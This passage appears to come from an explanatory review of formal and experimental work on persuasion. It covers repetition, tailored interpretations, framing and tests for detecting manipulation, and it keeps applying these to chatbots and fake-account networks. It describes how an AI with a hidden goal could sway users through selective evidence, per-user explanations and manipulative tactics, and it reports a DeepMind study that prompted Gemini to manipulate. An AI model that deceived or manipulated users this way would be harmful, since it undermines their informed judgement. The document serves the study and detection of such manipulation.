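The laboratory evidence doesn't settle whether people multiply or average. In Enke and Zimmermann's experiment with four computers, people who ignored the overlap gave one reading too much weight. But an average can't exceed the highest reading, however often that reading is repeated, so the experiment is good evidence of double-counting but not of the unlimited amplification that the theorem needs. In Kahneman and Tversky's card problem, ten times as many cards in the same proportions hardly changed the median answer. If people treat a hundred messages like a hundred cards, most of the repetition has little effect.

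But those people saw all the cards at once. In Benjamin's pooled estimates, people underinferred less when evidence came one piece at a time. A hundred messages spread over several weeks may therefore move people more than the same hundred shown all at once.

### Releasing evidence in steps

A sender gains nothing by releasing evidence to a Bayesian in steps, because a single signal can produce the same final beliefs with the same probabilities. Azrieli and Das show that releasing it in steps can help against a conservative receiver, who never becomes completely certain of anything and treats her belief after each message as the prior for the next.

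Imagine a donor who starts at 50% and always puts half the weight on her current belief. The charity wants her belief in its cause to be as high as possible. A single message can't raise her average belief, since conservatism preserves the cap. But suppose the charity reveals whether its cause is good. If it isn't, her belief falls to 25% and the charity stops. If it is, her belief rises to 75%, and the charity presents conclusive proof again, which takes her to 87.5%. Her average belief is now

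0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 87.5% ≈ 56%

If the charity keeps repeating the good news, the average approaches 62.5%. Azrieli and Das found a plan that reaches about 63.5%. The charity first runs an easier test, which every good cause passes and bad causes pass 41.5% of the time, and reveals the truth only if the cause passes. They don't know the best possible plan, but no plan can raise the average above 75%, because her average belief in a bad cause never rises above 50%.

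In the courtroom example, the prior probability of guilt is 25%, and the judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. When she updates, she gives half the weight to her prior and half to the Bayesian posterior. With one message, the prosecutor can get a third of defendants convicted. But even after proof that a defendant is innocent, she still thinks guilt is 12.5% likely, so he can keep ordering tests that are almost always right until enough false positives persuade her. Repetition still has a limit. Her average belief that an innocent defendant is guilty never rises above 25%, so at most half of innocent defendants can reach the 50% threshold. Even if every guilty defendant is convicted too, the total can't exceed 62.5% of all defendants.

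A Bayesian judge with that prior would convict at most half of defendants, so a patient prosecutor's limit is higher than the Bayesian one. But there is still a limit, unlike in the theorem on correlation neglect. A conservative judge updates too little after each message, but she doesn't count old evidence as new.

Repetition can also help the receiver. Suppose a patient is 50% sure that a treatment works, will accept it only if she is at least two thirds sure, and puts 80% of the weight on her current belief when she updates. Conclusive evidence that it works raises her belief only to 60%, so she refuses. When her doctor presents the evidence a second time, her belief rises to 68% and she accepts. Azrieli and Das prove that a sender who shares the receiver's goals gains from persuading her in steps whenever one message can't get her to act as well as she would with full information.

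Whether the sender gains from persuading in steps depends on how the receiver carries her beliefs from one message to the next. If something pulled her back to her original prior after each message, the sender could find it harder to gain this way. If she followed Bayes' rule throughout and her bias distorted only her final belief, persuading in steps wouldn't help him. Azrieli and Das cite an experiment in which many people's next belief depended on more than their last belief and the new evidence, so the model may not describe everyone.

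### When delay matters

For receivers who follow the Grether model, Kobayashi finds that α determines whether timing matters. If α is 1, no sender can gain from timing, whatever β is. The receiver ends up with the same belief whether she processes two signals together or one after the other, a property called divisibility. Kobayashi proves that, within a large class of updating rules, the sender is indifferent to timing in every situation only if the rule has this property. A judge with a β of 2 overreacts to evidence, but she doesn't overreact more if she gets it in instalments. (She would if she mistook copies of one message for new evidence.)

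If α is below 1, the prosecutor gains by sending a few empty messages before presenting his real evidence, because each one moves the judge's belief towards 50%. With α at 0.6 and β at 1, the conviction rate rises from 72% with no empty messages to 82% after one, 88% after two and 96% after four. With enough empty messages it approaches 100%, whatever the share of guilty defendants.

Kobayashi considers such extreme outcomes unnatural in some settings and suggests limiting the number of steps or using a different updating rule. The result also depends on the judge's threshold being 50%, the level to which empty messages move her belief. If she required 90% certainty, unlimited delay would raise the conviction rate only to about 38%, compared with 33% for a Bayesian. It seems more likely that the formula fails for empty messages than that a persuader could win almost every case by stalling.

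### Learning the receiver's bias

These plans assume that the sender knows how the receiver updates. If the receiver is conservative, the sender can learn how she updates from her decisions by gradually weakening his evidence. Pan and colleagues find that his total loss over T rounds then grows in proportion to log log T. With the more obvious method, binary search, he tests the middle of the range of possible biases and discards half of it each time, and his total loss grows in proportion to log T.

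Binary search leads to greater losses because it risks evidence that is too weak as readily as evidence that is too strong, even though weak evidence hurts the sender far more. A seller who doesn't know what a buyer will pay has the same problem, since a price slightly too low costs little and a price slightly too high loses the sale. Pan and colleagues' method ends each stage after at most one failure, then squares the step size, from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on. Six stages locate the bias to within one part in a million, whereas binary search needs about twenty tests, many of which could fail.

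The guarantee extends to any finite number of states and actions, and to priors and payoffs that change between rounds, under some further conditions. If the sender knows neither the receiver's bias nor her prior, his loss must in general grow at least as fast as log T, and nobody has proved that any method matches that rate. Noisy or partial feedback is also an open problem.

A sender could also prepare for several kinds of receiver. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, built simulated courts from transcripts of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey. They had language models play judges who followed Bayes' rule, conservatism, motivated reasoning or the Grether model. Small models trained as prosecutors against a variety of judges changed beliefs 2.5% to 12% more than models trained only against Bayesian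 judges, even when the receiver was GPT-5-mini. The gain is modest, and it is not yet known whether it would carry over to people, since the receivers were language models.

### Chatbots and coordinated accounts

Networks of fake accounts closely resemble the model of repeated messages. One operator controls many accounts that seem independent, and each extra message costs very little. A language model can also reword a claim a hundred times, which removes the most obvious sign that the messages have a common source. Because amplification depends on the number of messages, limiting that number would directly reduce it.

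But the theorem assumes the sender controls everything the receiver hears, and real users have other sources. In the plan with a hundred messages, one independent piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 would cancel the effect of about 26 messages. The operator could send 26 more to make up for it, but if the receiver accepted conclusive proof, no number of weak messages could overcome it.

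The theorem also assumes that she knows how accurate each source is, which she can hardly know about an anonymous account. According to *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026), someone who doubts a signal's stated accuracy underreacts if she suspects that the signal is uninformative, and overreacts if she suspects that it is perfectly informative. Simple copying therefore seems a more realistic threat than the plan against the investor, which needs many sources with known accuracy and exact control over when each is wrong.

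The theorem applies less well to a single chatbot, because the user knows that all its messages come from one source. She might still mistake related messages for independent evidence if the chatbot cites five articles that all rely on one study, or if she asks three assistants without realising that they run on the same model.

The step-by-step models suit chatbots better because a chatbot can choose each message based on the user's last reply, repeat points that help its case and mention only once those that hurt it. But in these models the receiver makes no decision until the sender has finished, while a real user can leave or decide at any point. The receiver also knows the sender's plan, whereas users seldom know a chatbot's.

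In Pan and colleagues' model, the sender sees a clear decision after every message, and the receiver's bias never changes. A shopping assistant that records purchases comes close to meeting the first condition. A chatbot that discusses politics usually sees only what the user writes. The user's bias may also vary by topic, because she may discount the chatbot's claims about politics much more than its claims about cooking.

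## What if the persuader also supplies the interpretation of the evidence?

A persuader who supplies the interpretation can exceed the average-belief cap without adding any evidence. A chatbot may tell a user nothing new about a politician's record or a share's past price, and still change her mind by explaining how to interpret it. The cap assumes that she already knows how likely each message was in each state. An explanation of the evidence is a claim about those likelihoods, so whoever explains the evidence also supplies the likelihoods she uses to judge it.

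Her protection then depends on how she judges explanations. In *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021), the receiver adopts whichever explanation best fits the data. She and the sender see the same data, and he can change neither the data nor her prior. He proposes an explanation, which assigns the data a probability in each state. She compares it with her default explanation, the one she would have used without him, by working out how likely each makes the data:

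fit = Σ P(data | state, according to the explanation) × P(state)

The receiver adopts the explanation that fits the data better and then applies Bayes' rule correctly. She doesn't discount an explanation because the sender gains from it or chose it after seeing the data.

Suppose an investor is considering an entrepreneur's sixth start-up. The first two failed and the next three succeeded. She starts out thinking every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, and by default assumes that one rate applied throughout. On that view, the next start-up has a 57% chance of success. A persuader tells her that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three start-ups count, which raises the chance to 80%. She adopts his explanation, even if hers is true, because the data have a probability of 1/12 under his and only 1/60 under hers.

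His explanation wins because he could place the change exactly where the entrepreneur's luck turned. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find the same pattern in *Good to Great*, a best-selling management book whose author, Jim Collins, picked 11 companies because their shares had done exceptionally well for 15 years. The claim that something changed at the start of those years made the companies' returns eight times as likely as the claim that nothing had changed. But when nearly 20 more years of returns, which Collins hadn't seen, were added, the claim of a change made the returns 25% less likely than the claim of no change did.

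### How far a belief can move

Fit does limit the persuader. Let p be the receiver's prior for some state and q her posterior once she has adopted his explanation. By Bayes' rule,

q = P(data | state, according to his explanation) × p / (fit of his explanation)

The first term on the right can't exceed 1, and his explanation must fit at least as well as her default. Therefore

q ≤ p / (fit of her default explanation)

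If she is willing to consider any explanation at all, he can reach every set of beliefs that meets this condition in each state. He sets the probability of the data in each state to

(posterior wanted × fit of her default) / prior

The condition keeps these probabilities from exceeding 1. The persuader's explanation then fits the evidence exactly as well as the receiver's own, so she adopts it if she settles ties in his favour.

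The bound reflects a trade-off between how well an interpretation fits the evidence and how far it moves beliefs. A persuader can't convince a basketball fan that one made free throw shows a player is the next LeBron James. If only such players made free throws, successful free throws would be rare, and the fan knows they are common.

In an example from Schwartzstein and Sunderam, a broker wants an investor to buy a fund. She thinks it has a 20% chance of being good and will buy if that rises to 50%. The fund had high returns last year, and by default she believes that 75% of good funds and 25% of bad ones have high returns. The fit of her default, meaning the probability it gives to high returns, is 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.35. Her belief that the fund is good therefore rises to 0.15/0.35, or 43%, and she doesn't buy. The broker can raise it to at most 0.2/0.35, or 57%, by claiming that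 all good funds and 18.75% of bad ones have high returns. If he claimed that only good funds have high returns, accepting this would make her certain that the fund is good, but she would reject the explanation because its fit is only 0.2, lower than her default's. Had her prior been 10%, the bound would have been 33%, and no explanation could have persuaded her to buy.

The bound loosens when the data are unusual, even if they are equally strong evidence that the fund is good. Suppose the fund had very high returns, which she expects from 15% of good funds and 5% of bad ones. The ratio is still three to one, so on her own she would still reach 43%. But the fit of her default is now 0.07, and 0.2/0.07 is more than 1, so the broker can make her certain that the fund is good.

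Accepting whichever interpretation best fits the evidence is a serious weakness, because any long and detailed record is improbable under every honest explanation, and a persuader can tailor an interpretation that fits better. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that with enough data open to interpretation, a persuader can produce any belief not ruled out by the unambiguous data, which the receiver will read in only one way. With enough unambiguous data, the persuader can no longer mislead the receiver.

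### What happens to the average belief

The bound applies to each message separately, so a gain after one message need not be offset by a loss after another. In the example of the judge who puts guilt at 30% and knows the prosecutor's plan, suppose the prosecutor may now also argue about what the result means. Message g arrives 60% of the time, so the bound after g is 0.3/0.6, or 50%, which she has already reached. Message i arrives 40% of the time and proves innocence, but the bound after i is 0.3/0.4, or 75%. The prosecutor can reach it by arguing that guilty defendants always produce i, perhaps because they cover their tracks, and that only one innocent defendant in seven does. This explanation fits the message as well as the true one does, so she convicts every defendant. Her average belief in guilt is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.6, twice her prior.

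If the receiver's default explanation is the true one, the highest average belief a persuader can produce is

Σ (the smaller of P(message) and p)

With two possible messages, this is at most twice the prior. Once every possible message has a probability below p, it is 1, so there is no longer any limit.

These figures assume a receiver who will entertain any explanation, which Schwartzstein and Sunderam call unrealistic. A real judge would probably reject the claim that an alibi proves guilt. The start-up investor's estimate rises to 99% if she accepts any story, but to 80% if she accepts only stories about a change in the entrepreneur. A suspicious receiver, who requires a biased persuader's explanations to fit the evidence better, can still be misled, and she also responds less to evidence he interprets correctly.

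### Explanations prepared in advance

The prosecutor could tell the judge one story after g and the opposite story after i because he spoke after seeing the result. *Tailored Stories* (Aina, 2024) studies a sender who must speak before the result and never learns it. He may offer several explanations, and the receiver later adopts the one that best fits what she sees.

In one of Aina's examples, a politician promotes two stories before an election. In the official account, the count is 99% reliable. In the conspiracy theory, he is almost never declared the winner if he really won, and the count is random if he lost. A voter who gives him a 70% chance of winning fairly adopts the official account if he is declared the winner, and her belief that he really won rises to 99.6%. If he is declared the loser, the theory fits better, and her belief still rises, to 82%. A voter who starts at 30% ends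 below 1% whatever the result. The same two stories therefore move voters' beliefs further apart, with the dividing line at a prior of one third.

Aina sees signs of this in surveys from the 2020 American presidential election. The gap between Democrats and Republicans in confidence that their own votes were counted accurately grew from 10.9 percentage points before the election to 51.7 afterwards. The evidence is only suggestive, because the losing side also lost confidence after earlier elections, though by less.

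A sender who speaks in advance faces a constraint because his explanations compete with each other. Any one explanation's fits, added up over all possible messages, total 1. The explanation that wins after each message fits that message at least as well, so the winners' fits must total at least 1. An explanation that raises belief in a state from p to q can have a fit of at most p/q. If the judge has no default explanation, and the prosecutor wants her at the same belief q after either of two messages, he therefore needs

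0.3/q + 0.3/q ≥ 1

The highest such q is 60%, which is enough for her to convict every defendant. If her prior were 50%, he could make her certain of guilt after either message. Aina proves that a sender can produce any beliefs he likes whenever every state's prior is at least one divided by the number of possible messages.

He can escape even this constraint by persuading her that another result is possible, even though it never occurs. An explanation can fit that imaginary result perfectly without changing her belief, so the total reaches 1 before the real messages are counted.

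The receiver is better protected if she has a default explanation, because each of the sender's explanations must then fit the evidence better than hers does. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's bound then applies again after every message. Aina shows that, with such a receiver, a sender who prepares his explanations in advance can do as well as one who waits for the result.

Besides their model of redacted messages, Eliaz, Spiegler and Thysen have studied a sender who tells the receiver how to interpret his messages. As Aina describes it, the receiver can't work out what the messages mean, and the sender can base his interpretation on both the message and the true state. A chatbot that reports facts and explains them in the same reply is closer to this sender than to one who must prepare his interpretations beforehand.

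### Rival interpreters and private conversations

Competition between persuaders doesn't solve the problem if the receiver still picks the explanation that best fits the evidence. Suppose a defence lawyer answers the prosecutor by saying that the evidence was bound to turn up whether or not the defendant was guilty. This explanation has a fit of 1, the highest possible, and it leaves the judge's belief in guilt at her prior of 30%, so she acquits everyone. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that when persuaders want opposite things and the receiver will consider any explanation, her belief always ends at her prior. The average-belief cap holds again, but only because she learns nothing from the evidence.

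Someone who wants her to believe the truth may do better with a false explanation. In the start-up case, one false explanation leads to the correct forecast of 57% and fits the data 29 times as well as the true one. The optimistic persuader can raise the forecast to 99% against a rival who insists on the true explanation, but only to 76% against a rival who uses this false one. Schwartzstein and Sunderam suggest that a climate scientist who admits that some variation in temperature is just noise has the same disadvantage as the truthful rival.

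Having to give everyone the same explanation in public restrains a persuader more reliably. Suppose the broker has a second client, who gives the fund a 40% chance of being good and thinks that 64% of funds have high returns, whether the funds are good or bad. In private, the broker can bring the first client's belief that the fund is good to 57% and the second's to 62.5%, and both buy. No single explanation persuades both, because any that fits the evidence well enough to persuade the second client leaves the first at 38% or lower. A chatbot that talks to each user separately avoids this difficulty.

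### An experiment with advisers and investors

Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, tested whether people choose explanations by how well they fit the evidence. Investors saw whether a fictional company had succeeded or failed in each of ten years. They knew that the company had changed its chief executive once, after one of years two through eight, and that its chance of success was constant under each chief executive. They estimated the current chance of success, and a more accurate estimate made them more likely to win a bonus.

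Before answering, each investor got a message from an adviser stating when the change happened and the chance of success before and after it. One type of adviser earned more when the investor's estimate was high, another when it was low, and a third when it was accurate. Investors knew that each type was equally likely but not which type they had.

Only the company's current chance of success affected anyone's pay, so the rest of the message served to explain the company's record. Suppose the company succeeded in one of its first three years, all of the next three and two of the last four. The true chance of success fell from 66% to 50% after year six. An adviser who wants a high estimate can say that the chance rose from 33% to 72% after year three. The ten years of results are about 1.6 times as likely under this story as under the truth.

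In one version of the experiment, advisers knew the true figures. In another, they knew only what the investors knew, and the investors were aware of this, so a fully strategic investor would have ignored them. Yet in both versions, investors whose advisers wanted a high estimate gave higher estimates than those whose advisers wanted a low one. *Narrative Persuasion 3* (2025), the registered plan for a follow-up, reports a modest persuasion effect of 4.8 percentage points in the version with equal knowledge.

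In a third version, a computer sent a competing message, and the investor had to choose between it and the human adviser's story. Barron and Fries had the computer send the exact truth in the first round, and investors preferred the adviser's story 49% of the time, about as often as if they had chosen at random. Not all of those stories were misleading, since some advisers earned more when the investor chose accurately.

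Later rounds tested the effect of fit directly. The computer always gave the true current chance of success, but paired it with either a well-fitting account of the past or a random one. Investors were less likely to choose the computer's message when the account fitted badly, even though the current chance, which was the part that mattered to them, was just as accurate. Human advisers saw the computer's message before writing their own. When it fitted well, they made their own stories fit better and exaggerated less, as the theory predicts.

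People didn't always follow the rule, and sometimes chose the story with the slightly worse fit. Barron and Fries also tried three changes meant to protect investors, such as having them form their own view of the data first. None brought the average investor closer to the truth. The experiment is good evidence that people find better-fitting stories more persuasive. But it can't show how large the effect would be in an open conversation, because ten successes and failures leave much less room for interpretation than a political record or a medical history.

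### Framing, and questions that change beliefs

A persuader can also change how people see a question before presenting any evidence. According to Cheng and colleagues, Dütting and co-authors combined this framing with the persuader's usual choice of signal. They used language models as proxies for the beliefs a framing produces, and worked out when a persuader can feasibly compute the best framing, alone or together with the best signal.

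Framing that raised the judge's prior would help the prosecutor in the same way as a prior that was too high from the start. If it raised her prior from 30% to 40% while the true share of guilty defendants stayed at 30%, he could convict 77% of defendants instead of 60%. A language model can search through many framings with little compute, but its reactions to them are only a guide to how a person would react.

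Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky go furthest in *Preparing a (quantum) belief system* (2018), which uses the mathematics of quantum mechanics to describe people who can't hold two perspectives on something at once. They don't claim that the brain is a quantum device. They represent a belief as an arrow of length one, whose squared coordinates along a pair of axes are the probabilities of a question's two answers. A question from an incompatible perspective has different axes, and answering it turns the arrow onto one of them.

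In their example, a shopper gives a second-hand phone a 20% chance of being excellent. It is worth €100 to her if it is excellent and nothing if it isn't, so she values it at €20 and won't buy it for €30. The seller gets her to find out whether her favourite celebrity has one. The axes for glamour lie at 45 degrees to those for quality, so after either answer the arrow representing her belief is midway between "excellent" and "standard". She now gives the phone a 50% chance, values it at €50 and buys it. Raising the question without answering it has the same effect.

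Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky prove that a sender can bring such a person to any belief, with probability as close to one as he likes, by asking her a suitable sequence of questions. He first asks a question that has the target belief as one of its answers. If she gives a different answer, he asks a second question that unsettles her belief, then asks the first again. Each further pair of questions has a 50% chance of success, so the chance that he still hasn't succeeded after ten pairs is less than one in a thousand.

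They don't expect this to happen in practice. Asking questions takes the sender time and money, people get tired or annoyed, and he may not be able to come up with the questions he needs. They find a single change of focus, as in the phone example, more plausible, but they report no experiment on it. A chatbot could ask questions with much less time and money, but the shopper could still get impatient, and it would still be hard to find a question that makes her forget what she knew about quality.

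## How can manipulation be told apart from justified belief change?

Honest evidence changes people's minds too, so a trial that measures people's beliefs before and after they talk to an AI can't show whether the AI manipulated them from the size of the change alone. The average-belief cap offers a better standard because it sets what a well-informed Bayesian would believe on average across everything the AI might have told her. But applying it takes more than a before-and-after comparison.

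### Why one claim isn't enough

Suppose an AI discusses a long list of factual claims, half of which are true. It argues in favour of every claim and shows a supporting document whenever one exists, which is the case for 90% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones. The rest of what it writes would be the same either way, so only the presence or absence of a document tells the user anything. A Bayesian who knows all this starts at 50% and ends at one of two beliefs:

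after a document: 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 60%

after no document: 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 20%

A user with selection neglect gives each document the right weight but doesn't notice when one is missing, so she stays at 50% when the AI has nothing to show.

| | Bayesian | User who ignores missing documents |
|---|---|---|
| Belief after a document | 60% | 60% |
| Belief after no document | 20% | 50% |
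| Average on true claims | 56% | 59% |
| Average on false claims | 44% | 56% |
| Average on all claims | 50% | 57.5% |

If a researcher tests one claim that has a document, both users move from 50% to 60%. Recruiting thousands of participants doesn't help, because they all see the same document. Neither does picking a claim known to be false, since three in five false claims have a document and a Bayesian's belief rises on each of those.

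Testing many true claims isn't much better. Both users become more confident on average, as a Bayesian should when a claim is true, and their averages differ by only three points. The difference is clear on the false claims, where the Bayesian's average confidence falls by six points and the other user's rises by six. Across all the claims, true and false, average confidence changes only for the user who ignores missing documents.

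### An experiment that would test the cap

The example suggests that a proper test needs many claims, because a short list could have too many or too few documents by chance. With ten claims, a Bayesian's average would typically differ from 50% by about five points, and with a hundred, by less than two. The researcher also has to know which claims are true, to get the proportions right and to check participants' answers.

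Participants should state probabilities. If they instead say how strongly they support a policy, their answers may change because the conversation made them care about something new, and the cap doesn't limit that kind of change.

Participants' average prior must also match the share of claims that are true, because otherwise honest evidence would shift that average. The researcher could tell participants that half of the claims are true. Or she could first ask a separate group how likely each claim is to be true, then choose claims so that, for example, 30% of those given a 30% chance are true.

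The cap also assumes that participants know the AI's policy, so the researcher has to disclose it, including the 90% and the 60%. Disclosing it to only half of the participants would help separate the two routes to manipulation. If informed participants average 50% and the others 57.5%, the AI gained from the uninformed group's false beliefs about how it chooses its messages. If both groups average 57.5%, the informed group must be updating incorrectly. Disclosure may also remind people to look for missing documents, so the informed group could do better than ordinary users. For a real chatbot, the researcher would first have to estimate the policy by running the chatbot on many true and false claims and recording its output.

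Finally, a coin toss should decide which side the AI argues. If the AI argued the true side 80% of the time, a Bayesian who knew this and started at 50% would be right to move 30 points towards the AI's side before reading its argument. When the side is independent of the truth, a Bayesian's average movement towards it is zero. Arguing both sides equally often also cancels out any tendency to give higher answers the second time.

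A receiver can pass this test and still have false beliefs. The investor who mistook coordinated sources for independent ones was wrong nearly every time, yet her average belief did not change. The researcher should therefore also check calibration by comparing each stated probability with how often claims given that probability are true. For example, when the user who ignores missing documents still gives the claim a 50% probability after a conversation, it is true only 20% of the time.

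### Comparing movement with uncertainty

Researchers often don't know the right answers or the strength of the evidence. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) presents a test that requires neither. It compares movement, which is the sum of the squared changes in someone's belief p, with the fall in uncertainty, where uncertainty is p(1 − p). For a Bayesian, the two are equal on average. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler later applied this test to betting markets.

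The prosecutor's plan confirms this for the Bayesian judge, who starts at 0.3 and ends at 0.5 in 60% of cases and at 0 in the rest:

movement = 0.6 × (0.5 − 0.3)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.06

fall in uncertainty = 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.06

The judge with a β of 2 ends at 0.5 in 76% of cases. Her movement is about 0.052, but her uncertainty falls by only 0.020, so her beliefs move about two and a half times as much as they should. For the judge with a β of 0.5, movement is 0.069 and uncertainty falls by 0.103, so her beliefs move too little.

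The equality also holds over a series of messages. In an example from Augenblick and Rabin, someone watches two tosses of a fair coin and estimates the chance that both will be heads, updating after each toss. She starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, she drops to 0%, for a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, she rises to 50%, and the second toss takes her to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The average is 3/16, which equals her initial uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

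Even a single person's record can be suspicious if her beliefs swing enough. If she is Bayesian, starts at 50% and eventually learns the answer, there is at most a 5% chance that her total movement (the sum of her squared changes in belief) exceeds about 2.07. She would pass that total by swinging between 30% and 70% thirteen times, which is more than most conversations with a chatbot would allow. However, no single record of very small movements can show that someone isn't Bayesian.

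The test works better on large collections of beliefs. Between 2011 and 2014, more than 3,000 forecasters repeatedly estimated the probabilities of nearly 300 geopolitical events, and their beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Forecasters whose beliefs moved too much on one event tended to show the same pattern on others, so the excess seems to be partly a stable trait. Overreaction and base-rate neglect produce too much movement, while underreaction or a strong enough tendency to favour one's current view produces too little.

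It is much less useful for catching a persuader. For a single message, the gap between movement and the fall in uncertainty is

(2 × prior − 1) × (prior − average posterior)

If the prior is 50%, this is zero no matter how far the average belief has shifted. In the document example, the movement and the fall in uncertainty are both 0.0075 for the user who ignores missing documents, so she passes the test. If only 30% of the claims were true and she started at 30%, her beliefs would move too much. If both figures were 70%, her beliefs would move too little by the same amount, and a researcher who pooled the two sets of claims would find nothing wrong. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that other tests are better at detecting a drift towards one particular answer, which is what a persuader usually wants.

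The test also requires probabilities of definite events. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if someone reports only an expected value, such as their forecast of next quarter's inflation, no sequence of reports is suspicious in itself. Large changes in the forecast may be reasonable if the possible outcomes are far enough apart. A score for how much someone likes a policy has the same problem.

### The Martingale Score

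A related measure tests whether the direction of a change in belief is predictable from the starting belief. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, devised it for language models that reason step by step. They fit a line to many pairs of beliefs:

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

M is the Martingale Score, which should be zero for a Bayesian. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, a pattern He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.1, a belief of 80% would rise, on average, six points more than a belief of 20% at each step of reasoning.

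He et al. tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, contested opinions from an internet forum and decisions about academic papers. Another model read each step of the reasoning and estimated how strongly it supported a conclusion. When the models reasoned alone, 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and instructions had a positive score. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for contested opinions. Telling models to think critically made little difference overall.

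A positive score could mean that the first belief was too cautious or that the last was too confident. For forecasting, overconfidence in the last belief looks more likely, because higher scores went with less accurate predictions. He et al. found no such link for the decisions about papers.

The score M can be zero even when an AI has persuaded people. If it raised every user's belief by ten points, the change wouldn't depend on where anyone started, so the whole effect would be in the constant. A researcher using the method on people would therefore have to check both M and the constant.

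### Noise in reported beliefs

People rarely report exactly what they believe, and models that estimate beliefs from text also make errors. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) show that random errors distort both tests in the same direction, making a perfectly rational person appear to overreact.

If the errors have variance σ², they add 2σ² to the movement measured at each step and leave the average fall in uncertainty unchanged. The judge with a β of 2 had an excess movement of about 0.032, and a Bayesian judge with errors of roughly 13 percentage points in each report would have the same excess. Augenblick and Rabin count random errors that large as a departure from rationality in themselves, but such errors are not what a researcher looking for manipulation is trying to detect.

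For the Martingale Score, a rational person with noisy reports would get

M = −σ² / (variance of true beliefs + σ²)

Someone whose first answer was too high by chance will probably give a lower one next time, so random errors in the answers lower M. If true beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 points and the errors have one of 10 points, M is −0.2. Such errors can't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found, and the models may have been more entrenched than the scores suggest.

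Akke and colleagues correct for the noise by using a third report. An error in one report shifts the changes before and after it in opposite directions, so the size of this pattern measures how noisy the reports are. In simulations of a perfectly rational reasoner with noisy reports, the usual methods gave a Martingale Score of −0.035 and an excess movement of 0.024, and the correction brought both close to zero.

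They then tested five language models that chose chemistry and biology experiments in batches and received the results of each batch. Even after correction, the models gave new results too much weight, not too little. This is compatible with the finding of entrenchment, because the models in that study were mostly reasoning without new data. The same model may stick to its initial estimate while reasoning alone but revise it too much when new results arrive.

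A trial that measures beliefs only before and after a conversation doesn't have the third report that the correction needs. Asking the question twice beforehand would supply one, but participants might repeat their first answer. The correction also assumes the errors are independent, and it can't distinguish noise from a real overreaction that the next message reverses. Comparing average beliefs avoids most of these problems, because errors that are as often too high as too low cancel out.

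### Google DeepMind's study of harmful manipulation

Another approach is to look at both what the AI does and how people respond. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro this way in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They call the rate at which the model uses manipulative tactics "propensity" and the effect on people "efficacy".

Participants rated their view of a public policy from 0 to 100, divided $1,000 or a similar sum between a safe and a risky fund, both fictitious, or chose between two fictitious health supplements. A third of them then turned over cards with arguments favouring one side. The others exchanged at least five messages with the model, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side. The model was instructed not to invent facts or deceive anyone for half of these people, and to use specific manipulative tactics for the other half.

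Participants who started on the opposite side of the midpoint from the cards or the model counted as having flipped if they crossed it. The rest counted as having strengthened their belief if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 40 to 15.

In the policy experiments, participants could then sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. In the finance and health experiments, they could ask to see an adviser. Finance participants could also invest a small extra bonus in their chosen strategy, and health participants could give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The campaign groups and investments weren't real, but participants learned this only at the end.

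The table shows the share of participants with each outcome, calculated from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues report.

| Outcome | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened belief | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: flipped belief | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: strengthened belief | 17% | 42% | 49% |
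| Finance: flipped belief | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: strengthened belief | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: flipped belief | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In the policy experiments, both versions of the AI changed more beliefs than the cards did and got more signatures, but the difference in donations could be due to chance. In the finance experiments, the AI had large effects on beliefs and a smaller one on investing. In the health experiments, the AI that was told to manipulate flipped more beliefs than the cards did, while the other version strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. Neither version clearly affected what people did.

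The cards may explain part of the difference between topics. The health cards looked like reviews from other users, and they changed more minds than the cards on the other two topics. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, possibly because its safety training made it stick closely to its instructions. Results also varied by country, and India differed from Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

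To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues had another language model search the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and pressure to conform. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of the model's messages when the instructions called for manipulation and in 8.8% when they didn't. But the share of flipped beliefs was 49% with those instructions and 46% without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

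People changed their minds less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often in those where it blamed an outside group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear or guilt when someone was already resisting.

The tactics are also hard to identify. The model that searched for them was right on about 95% of clear examples, but it matched ordinary people's judgements in only 57% of difficult cases. Experts agreed with the model more than with ordinary people, but still only weakly (0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

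### What the study can say about the cap

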